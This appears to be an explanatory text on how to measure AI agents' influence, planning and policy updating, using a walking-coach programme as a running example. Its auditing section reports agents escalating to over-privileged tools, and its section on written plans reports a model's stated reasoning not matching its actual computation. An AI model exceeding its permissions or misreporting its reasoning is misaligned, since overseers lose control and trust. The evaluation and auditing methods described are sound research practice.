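Empowerment shows how much influence is available, not whether the system uses it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, quote the researcher Philippe Capdepuy on this point: "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." If the four messages had four distinct results, every system in the table above would have an empowerment of 2 bits, including the one that never changes its message. Abel and colleagues also allow the maximum to range over a restricted set of policies. Limiting a system's actions, memory or computing power can then lower its empowerment, and restricting the set to the system's actual policy gives the influence it really exerts. (Their other quantity, plasticity, is the influence running the opposite way, from what a system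 observes to what it does.)

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the influence serves a goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a robot that decides which of the person's controls will work. In the first setting, the person can flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, but the routes to the goals are blocked. With eight distinguishable options at each of three steps, the person can produce 512 different histories, which is 9 bits. In the second setting, the switches don't work and the person can reach any of the goals, but there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first setting.

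Those switches are an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal. Even there, only 58% of the time was the state with the highest empowerment also the one whose outcomes revealed most about the person's goal. Outcomes can also reveal a goal without achieving it, as with the consistently mismatched messages. In another of their examples, rewiring the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other one cuts the success rate from 90% to zero but leaves the information unchanged at 0.9 bits.

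In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure the influence that agents actually exert, using records of their actions and what followed. In customer-service tests, estimated influence rose with task performance (a rank correlation of 0.71), while the variety of states the agents visited fell as performance rose (−0.71). More capable models made fewer distinct tool calls. The comparison covered only three sizes of one older model in two domains, but it suggests that varied behaviour can be a poor measure of skill.

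The estimate also failed in one of those domains, retail, where all three models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller models invented many invalid tool calls, and each call produced a different error message, so their actions carried a lot of information into later states without achieving anything.

### Executing a policy and generating one

Version A of the walking programme follows a script, version C selects from a menu, and version E combines general tools into courses of action. For example, E could find a hiking group online, check the calendar and phone to book a place.

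Foster describes a similar continuum, from a fixed procedure through a "parameterized policy" and a planner to an "open-ended policy generator". At each step, more of the behaviour is settled while the system runs rather than at design time. The Kubernetes operator belongs near the start because it only executes the policy its developer wrote, while agents that generate a course of action from a goal belong at the far end.

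Using a language model does not by itself move a program along this continuum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "workflow" for a program in which a developer fixes the order of the steps and some steps call a model. Such a program could have a model write a newly worded message every evening at six, but it would still be doing what A does.

Foster discusses two cases that make the distinction harder to draw. One is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Such a system can behave in ways its designers never expected, which looks like generating a policy. Foster replies that the test is whether designers had to model the task explicitly or list the relevant behaviours in advance, not whether the behaviour is new. By this standard, C is still selecting from a menu that people wrote, even when its selections are surprising.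 AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but the rules of Go define every legal move.

This reply works less well for a robot that learns to walk by moving its joints. Its designers listed the joint movements but not the gait, and many learning methods don't need a model of how the body will respond. The robot composes something new, although only for the task it trained on. It belongs somewhere in the middle, which is a good reason to treat the distinction as a continuum.

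The other hard case is a frozen model, whose internal numbers no longer change. Nobody wrote down the call to the hiking group as a course of action, even though, in a sense, everything E does executes a policy that existed before launch. At the smallest scale E even selects from a menu, because its model picks each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary.

Both descriptions are correct, so E can be very flexible without any policy updating.

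The distinction still has a practical use. An inspector can read B's rule before launch and know everything B could do. E's rule also exists before launch, but it consists of a vast number of learned values, and no inspector could find the phone call by reading them. Foster concludes that the generator that produces the policy now has to be verified, rather than a particular policy. In practice, the inspector has to put E in many situations and see what it does.

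### Auditing a system

An audit begins with a list of tools and permissions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) offers a useful way to sort the tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the system. Each can be narrow, like an action tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, or general, like an action tool that controls a web browser. E's step counter is a narrow perception tool.

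The number of tools is a poor guide to the number of possible actions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of programming agents, describes one agent whose only tool is a command line. That tool covers all four of the study's tool categories because the agent can use it to run other programs. Several tools can also allow the same action. Stein points out that ChatGPT could reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's password, or code with the right access keys. Removing the dedicated tool would therefore not necessarily stop ChatGPT from opening a file there.

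The auditor should record permissions in their own column. If E proposes an email and a person blocks it, the auditor should still record the proposal, since it shows what E chose. Permissions can also change during a run. *Inside the Scaffold* describes a tool that lets a model request wider access mid-session.

The next step is to vary the situation while keeping the goal the same. For E, the auditor could set up a test copy with a dummy inbox, so that no real friend receives anything. The test could start from an ordinary case, such as a dry Tuesday with a free evening and 3,000 steps by noon. The auditor then changes one fact at a time: it rains, a meeting fills the evening, a friend writes to say she is free, or the walker reports a sore knee. The log should show each action, its recipient and its timing, so that the auditor can see which parts of the intervention changed. If E emails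 the friend only when she is free, it is responding to the situation, whereas emailing her just as often in every case is a habit.

Each situation needs many runs, because with only one, every difference between actions counts as a response to the situation. In a test of four situations with one run each, a system that picks among four messages at random would score about 1.3 bits on average, even though its true mutual information is zero. Repeated runs show how much the actions vary when the situation stays the same. The auditor can also shuffle the situation labels in the log and recalculate. If the score hardly drops, most of it came from chance variation.

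Some of the situations should include failures. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents built on many mainstream models choose tools with more power than the job requires, or escalate to them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents did this more often after temporary failures. An audit in which every tool works the first time could miss that behaviour. The auditor might make the calendar fail once and see whether E tries again or goes through the walker's email to find the same appointment.

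Differences in wording can also distort counts taken from the log. Song and colleagues tested a simple counting method that treated "agent is located at x=2,y=1" and "agent stands at x,y=2,1" as different states, and its errors were several times larger than those of a method that recognised them as the same. An auditor of E should group messages by what they ask the walker to do before counting them, unless the audit is about the wording itself. Failed tool calls should go in a single separate category, or a system that makes many different mistakes will look flexible.

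Unused tools are easy to miscount. Stein found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, but measured use by downloads, and a downloaded tool may never run. Similarly, a phone tool that E never uses during an audit adds to E's available actions but is no evidence of flexible choice. Crossing the tool off the list would also be a mistake, because the test situations may never have called for it. The auditor can check by adding a test situation in which a walking group takes bookings only by phone.

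## Testing whether a system plans

A system can fit each action closely to the situation without considering the actions that will follow. Version C of the walking programme chooses its messages this way, whereas version D predicts the combined effect of a week of messages before it sends the first. If both versions sent the same messages for a month, nobody could tell from the log which one had planned.

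### What planning consists of

A system that plans has a model of consequences, a way of predicting what its actions will lead to. It uses the model to compare sequences of actions and chooses its current action based on the comparison. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition, and does not require the model to be a separate, identifiable component as long as the system predicts consequences somehow.

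The model can be crude. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Three facts might be enough for a walking programme. Suppose that a morning message adds 100 steps to the day and an evening message adds 300, but that a morning message halves the effect of the evening one because the walker is tired of being nagged. The programme then has four options:

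| Morning | Evening | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Message | Nothing | 100 |
| Nothing | Message | 300 |
| Message | Message | 100 + 150 = 250 |

A system that considers only the next message sends one in the morning, because 100 is better than zero, and another in the evening, because 150 is better than zero. It ends the day with 250. A planner compares all four rows, sends nothing in the morning and gets 300.

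More generally, let m be the effect of the morning message, e the effect of the evening message on its own, and r the share of e that a morning message destroys. Sending both beats waiting when:

m > r × e

In the example, r × e is 150, so a morning message worth 100 steps should not be sent. A planner that has these numbers should send the morning message only when m is above 150.

How much a system plans depends on how far ahead it looks and how many sequences it compares. A programme that decides every morning and evening whether to send a message makes 14 decisions a week, which gives 16,384 possible schedules. If it can also choose among four messages, there are about 6 billion. Most planners therefore examine only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

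### Habits that look farsighted

A programme can stay silent in the morning without having planned to. The designer may have written a rule against messages before noon, or the programme may have learned to keep quiet by trial and error. If C received credit each night for the whole day's steps, days with a quiet morning would score 50 steps higher. C would then learn to stop sending morning messages, as the planner does, without predicting anything about the evening.

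Psychologists call a response like this a habit. An animal or person repeats it because it was rewarded before, regardless of what it would lead to now. Reinforcement learning researchers similarly distinguish "model-based" systems, which choose actions by predicting their consequences, from "model-free" ones, which choose actions based on what has worked before.

Habits take little computation and work as well as planning until circumstances change. Suppose the programme is told that the walker will be on a plane this evening with the phone off. An evening message would now add no steps, while a morning message would still add 100. A planner sends the message this morning. The programme that learned from daily totals sends nothing this morning, and would keep making the same choice on many such days until its estimates changed.

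The test therefore depends on the system's first choice after the news, before it has had any feedback on the new situation. The news must also be of a kind the system has not met before. If the walker flies every Thursday, the system can simply learn a separate habit for Thursdays.

### Tests of behaviour

Animal researchers based a test called outcome devaluation on this logic. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the lever's pellet, and others ill after they ate the free one. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had learned to avoid the lever's pellet pressed less than the others.

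The food had to be left out so that the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is bad. Adams later found that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses rather than 100 kept pressing anyway, which suggests that pressing had become a habit.

Devaluation experiments show that an animal's choice depends on the outcome it expects, but they don't show that the animal compares sequences of actions, because pressing a lever is a single step.

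In the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, a person first chooses left or right. Left leads to one pair of options 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. The person then picks one option from the pair and may win money. The odds of winning drift slowly over the session.

Trials with an unlikely transition distinguish planning from habit. Suppose someone chooses left, lands by chance in the pair that usually follows right, and wins. A person acting from habit would choose left again because it was just rewarded, while a planner would switch to right because it is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. If that pair now wins 60% of the time and the other wins 40%, choosing left wins 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) and choosing right wins 54%. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices were a mixture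 of the two patterns.

Scores on this task can overstate or understate how much a system plans. Thomas Akam and colleagues showed in 2015 that a system can pass by learning a fixed response such as "after a win in the right-hand pair, choose right". This is still a habit, though it uses more information than a simple one, and it develops only with long practice on the same task. People can also do badly because they have misunderstood the game. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people's choices looked mostly planned when the instructions were clearer. A language model given a confusing prompt might fail for the same reason.

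A judge could build a similar test for the walking programmes out of the morning and evening messages, by changing the numbers and recording the first choice after each change:

| Morning effect | Evening effect | Share a morning message destroys | Wait | Send in the morning too | A planner's morning choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 50% | 300 | 250 | Wait |
| 200 | 300 | 50% | 300 | 350 | Send |
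| 100 | 300 | 20% | 300 | 340 | Send |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 100 | Send |

A programme that always waits gets only the top row right, while one that always sends gets the other three right. A real test would therefore need equal numbers of cases where waiting is correct and where sending is correct, in a mixed order.

This test is too easy for version E if the prompt contains the numbers, because its language model can simply do the arithmetic. A harder version would replace the numbers with a log of past days from which E could work them out, and would give no hint that timing matters. The devaluation test also needs adapting, because if the judge tells E that steps no longer count, E only has to read its instruction. A better test is to mention in passing that the walking group E has been booking now meets in a café and stays there. E should then stop booking the group without anyone pointing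 out why.

The judge can also estimate how far ahead a system plans by varying the delay before the bad consequence. A morning message could weaken that evening's message in one version of the test, the next day's in another and the next week's in a third. The estimate is the delay at which the system stops taking the damage into account, though this is only a rough measure.

### What success at many goals implies

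Each of these tests covers a single task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, proves that any agent able to achieve a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also gives a procedure for recovering that model from the agent's choices alone.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a system can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly, without an internal model. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that this approach can't produce a general agent, because training an agent to reach distant goals also trains it to model the world, whether or not anyone intended that.

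They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent may make mistakes, but on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, or 90% of it if δ is 0.1.

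Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent. The theorem limits the error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a reminder really leads to a walk half the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 11, the estimate may be wrong by up to 24 percentage points, but at depth 101 it can be wrong by at most 7 points. An agent that can handle deep goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

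The recovery procedure gives the agent either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues. In a simplified walking example, the agent will send ten reminders and can aim for either "more than k walks" or "at most k walks". If it aims for more than four walks when k is four, but at most five when k is five, it is acting as though each reminder works about half the time. If each reminder actually had a 30% chance of working, a good agent would switch goals between k = 2 and k = 3.

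Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. For example, to choose between two messages today, C needs only to rank them by success rate, and the ranking is the same whether the rates are 50% and 30% or 5% and 3%.

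Richens and colleagues object to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often quote as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. They say the theorem counts any fixed rule as a model, even one that takes the same action in every state. By that standard, version A's nightly reminder would count as a model of the walker.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the newer theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An engineer could run a planner in advance for every situation and goal and store the best first moves in an enormous table. A program that looked up its moves in this table would satisfy the theorem, and the procedure would recover a good model from it, but the program would act without comparing possible moves.

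The assumptions also fit a walker poorly, because people's moods are hidden and their responses change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes the requirement that the agent see everything. It also shows that the agent can be less general, since the proof needs only goals that combine two different subgoals. Neither result covers a world whose rules change over time.

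### Looking inside a network

Researchers can look for the comparison itself by examining a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in search procedure.

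Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a feature from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid.

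The arrows also changed as the network computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some puzzles the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later moves.

They then altered the network's plans. They designed 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could. Without intervention, the network took the short path. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short path, and the pattern for the direction that led onto the long path at its start. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long path. For comparison, they repeated this with random patterns of similar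 size.

| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network's actions depend on its plans. The evidence that it compares plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the network drops one route and replaces it with another, though the network's benefit from extra time also supports it. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. They knew where to look for the plan for each square because the first network's layers have the same layout as the board, an advantage that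 E's judge would lack.

Language models have no such layout, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme, even though it produces text one piece at a time.

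When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green", and the new line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time. The choice of the last word also influenced the words before it. For example, the pattern for "rabbit" helped produce "like", which set up the comparison.

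Anthropic's summary describes this as planning many words ahead. In the rabbit line, the distance is seven words. Lindsey and colleagues found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had improvised the others or their method had missed the plan. Two candidate words being active at once suggests that the model compares them, but that is a much smaller task than predicting how a friend will react to an invitation.

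*What's the Plan?* tests the same idea with simpler methods that work on many language models. Steering these models' internal activity changed the rhyme they produced or their answer to a question. Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore not the only model that chooses words in preparation for a later word.

### Long tasks as indirect evidence

Few people who use an agent can inspect its network, but anyone can see whether it finishes a long job. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, turns this into a number. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a system is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to a system's successes and failures:

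P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Horizons have grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. METR gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on GPT-5, a model it added to its results in August 2025. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

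The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid an analysis of METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

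A long horizon makes planning more likely. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. The parts of its long tasks depend on one another, so an early decision can help or hurt much later.

Even so, finishing such a task does not show that a system looked ahead. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. A programmer can get a long way by reading the latest error message, fixing the error and running the program again. Similarly, a person can get out of many mazes, however long the route, by keeping one hand on the wall without thinking about where it leads. In contrast, solving a two-minute chess puzzle may require looking several moves ahead.

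Long tasks are better evidence of planning when the system cannot undo its mistakes, as in Sokoban, or when feedback arrives too late to help. E's work fits this description better than debugging does, because E can't unsend an email to the walker's friend. But METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead E plans when it arranges someone's week.

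### Written plans

Language-model agents often write out a plan before they act. E might write that it will not send a message this morning because doing so would weaken the one at six. The written reason may not be what produced the choice, so it doesn't prove that E planned.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple mismatch between how a model does a task and how it says it does it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

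E could similarly have learned from people's writing that a coach should not nag before breakfast, and then added a calculation that sounds like a reason. A plan can also be a formality, since E will write a numbered list before every task if the code around the model requires one, whether or not E consults the list later. If a developer supplied the steps, the list is evidence of the developer's planning.

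Conversely, a system can plan without writing a plan. The Sokoban network writes nothing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on "rabbit" without mentioning it.

A judge can test a written plan much as Bush and colleagues tested an internal one, by changing it and checking whether the system's choice changes. Suppose E predicts 300 extra steps from the evening message, 100 from the morning one, and half the evening effect lost if it sends both, so it decides to wait until evening. The judge stops the test copy, changes the 300 to 120, deletes E's conclusion and lets it continue. Waiting would now add 120 steps and sending both would add 160, so E should send the morning message. If it still waits, the calculation was probably not the reason for its choice.

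If E does switch, the judge should also try an edit that leaves the best choice unchanged, such as raising the 300 to 350. A system that switches only when an edit moves the numbers past the break-even point is using the comparison to choose, rather than reacting to any edit.

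## Testing whether a system updates its policy

A system can plan well without learning anything. If the walker starts a new job and no longer reads messages in the morning, version D of the walking programme will keep scheduling morning messages, because nothing it observes can change its model of their effects. Version C never plans, but it would gradually stop sending a message that no longer worked. To test whether a system can learn in this way, a judge first needs to know which parts of it can change.

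### What can change and how fast

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn from their work, covers every kind of learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The variable s is anything the system stores outside the weights, such as a file of notes, and e is the experience it learns from. The update procedure U can change θ, s or both, and n counts the updates.

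In version E, the language-model agent, a change can happen at four levels:

| Level | Example | Usual speed | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour within one conversation | The walker mentions a sore knee, and E stops suggesting hills | Seconds | Starting a new conversation |
| Stored memory | E writes "sore knee" in its notes file | Minutes | Deleting the note |
| Model weights | Developers train the model further on records of its work | Hours to weeks | Restoring the old weights |
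| The designers' next version | Developers replace the model or rewrite its instructions | Months | Going back to the old version |

The judge can use the last column to find where a change is stored. If E suggests hills again after the judge deletes the notes file and starts a new conversation, the change was not in the weights.

The levels also differ in who decides what to learn. E decides what goes into its notes, while developers decide what goes into the next version. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents partly by who makes these decisions. In its lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and how it updates. In the next tier, the agent decides both as it works. Commercial agents such as Codex follow predefined routines for memory but have some choice over what to keep.

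An agent can also learn how to use its memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes an inner loop that updates what the agent has stored and an outer loop that improves its rules for managing the store, while the model stays the same. For example, E might record in the inner loop that a friend turned down a walk on Monday, and learn in the outer loop to record which days friends are free.

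### One update, step by step

C uses Thompson sampling, and its updates can be done by hand. Suppose C has only two messages, X and Y, and counts a message as a success if the walker goes out within the hour. It starts from a uniform prior, under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1, 1). *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the rule for updating it: a success adds one to the first number, and a failure adds one to the second. If X succeeds 3 times in 10, its distribution becomes Beta(4, 8). If Y succeeds 6 times in 10, its distribution becomes Beta(7, 5). The estimated success rate is the first number divided by the sum of both:

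X: 4 / 12 ≈ 33%

Y: 7 / 12 ≈ 58%

Both estimates are a little closer to 50% than the raw results, because the prior counts as one extra success and one extra failure.

To choose today's message, C draws one possible success rate at random from each distribution and sends the message with the higher draw. C now sends X about one day in ten, down from half the time before it had any results. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the highest estimate, would send Y every day.

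Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each message, and these draws get closer to the true rate as results come in. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns against the common misunderstanding that the algorithm draws an outcome for each message, such as "walk" or "no walk". If C did that and broke ties at random, it would send X 37.5% of the time, and it would keep sending X about that often however much evidence it collected.

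C also changes its policy more slowly as it gathers more evidence. After the first ten tries of each message, nine failures in a row would bring Y's estimate down to X's. After a hundred tries of each with the same success rates, it would take 99 failures in a row. C gives a result from last year as much weight as one from yesterday, as if the walker never changed. Its designer could fix this by giving old results less weight.

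C's running tally counts as part of its policy here, since it lasts beyond the situations that produced it. One could object that C has a single fixed rule, which reads the tally and acts on it. Whether C updates its policy depends on the frame, as do other judgments about adaptation.

### Changing for a reason

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This definition is stricter than Franklin and Graesser's, and it also works as a test of policy updating.

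Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chance that going right leads to the cheese is:

P(success) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

The second term covers the lucky case in which the mouse slips left and the cheese happens to be there. If someone changes q to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this turns left. It should also respond to changes in the ice:

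| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Informed mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

If either probability is exactly 0.5, both directions succeed half the time, so we can't tell from the mouse's choice whether it has updated its policy. A judge designing a similar test should choose changes that make a different action clearly better.

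Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram whose ordinary nodes are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these variables has a "mechanism node", which sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism node for position holds p, the one for the cheese holds q, and the one for the choice holds the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism node to the choice's mechanism node means that the mouse's decision rule changes when the odds of finding the cheese change.

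It also matters when the experimenter changes q. In a "pre-policy" intervention, the change comes before the mouse settles on a rule, and the mouse knows about it. In a "post-policy" intervention, the change comes after the rule is set, so even a clever mouse goes right and usually finds nothing. An experimenter who made only post-policy changes could not tell the mouse from something that doesn't adapt, such as a rock. If the mouse learns over many trials, a pre-policy change lasts through all of them, while a post-policy change affects a single trial after learning ends.

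Kenton and colleagues also cut links in the diagram to test what the mouse is trying to achieve when it changes its rule. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it has no reason to adjust to where the cheese is likely to be. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it has no reason to adjust to the ice, because it wanted to reach a particular square only to get the cheese.

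A judge could use the same method on E. Suppose that in a test copy, phone calls to a walking group no longer lead to any extra steps, and E knows it. If E keeps adjusting its calls to get a warmer response from the group, it may be treating the calls as an end in themselves.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and the processes that made them

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Taken together, the thermostat and its design process therefore pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a policy learned from rewards and then frozen. It won't adapt by itself, but training in a changed world would have produced a different policy.

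They regard this as an insight into simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. It also makes the test very easy to pass. Version A only sends a reminder at six, but A and the health service together pass the test because the service would rewrite A if reminders made people walk less. The verdict is useful only if the judge says which system passed. In this case, the service, not A, updates the policy and chooses the intervention.

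The process can also introduce unintended influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommender systems, which choose content for people to read or watch, from changing people's opinions to get more clicks. Developers would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each person's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. But they usually build such models from records of past clicks. If content began to sway people differently, the records would change, which would change the model and then the policy. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which is evidence that it influences them for a reason.

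The verdict on frozen policies is harder to apply to language models. If the walker tells E that evening messages now keep her awake and put her off walking the next day, E will probably send them earlier, even though its weights haven't changed. Whether its policy has changed depends on whether the causal diagram includes the walker's remark among the things E observes. If it does, E may be following the same rule as before, roughly "send messages when they help". If it doesn't, E's rule for timing messages has changed because their effect has changed, just as the informed mouse's rule did.

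The first description can apply to any learner, including a person, because one can treat the learner as a fixed function of everything it has ever observed, and then nothing ever updates. A more useful question is what kinds of new information a system can act on. A thermostat with a "heater reversed" switch would adapt to the one change its designer foresaw, while E can act on information that nobody listed in advance. Frozen weights therefore don't show that E cannot update, especially as its policy includes its instructions and notes. But they limit how long some updates last, since E will lose anything it learned only from the conversation when the conversation ends.

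### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity, or how much its observations influence its actions, equals its environment's empowerment. In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's capacity to be influenced by her.

A system has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing, or if its actions depend only on the time or on its own past actions. Version A therefore scores zero. Version B, which sends a reminder when the noon step count is low, scores above zero even though its rule never changes, so this measure does not separate policy updating from flexible action choice. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that separates the two by measuring how far observations influence the system's choice of policy. On this variant, B scores zero and C scores above zero.

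They also prove that plasticity and empowerment compete:

Empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

The bound m is the smaller of the most information the observations could carry over a given period and the most the actions could carry. If C records only "walked" or "did not walk" each day, the 1-bit limit on its empowerment becomes a limit on its plasticity and empowerment combined. C would learn nothing new from the record if its messages completely determined whether the person walked. If the person ignored the messages, C could learn a lot from the record but would have no control.

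Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with another mouse, in a row of rooms that each have a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse gets as much new information as possible and has no control. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely and the mouse learns nothing. The rooms in between allow some of both. The limit applies only to influence within the same period, so an agent can spend one period mostly learning and another mostly in control.

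High plasticity is not good in itself. When Lucas and Precup programmed an agent to maximise plasticity in a world with two states, it ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world, the agent headed for a room where its moves had random results and avoided one where it could go wherever it chose. A walking programme built to maximise plasticity would seek out the least predictable walkers without helping them.

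### Dennett's four creatures

The philosopher Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, sorts creatures by how they come to act well:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed designs. Natural selection tests the designs, and only the successful ones survive.
- Skinnerian creatures try out different actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- Popperian creatures test actions in an inner model of the world first, which, in Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
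- Gregorian creatures also use tools that others have made, above all words, so they benefit from discoveries they did not make themselves.

Dennett describes an experiment that shows how inflexible a ready-made routine can be. Beavers dislike the sound of running water, which in nature often means a leak in the dam. When a researcher played recordings of the sound through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

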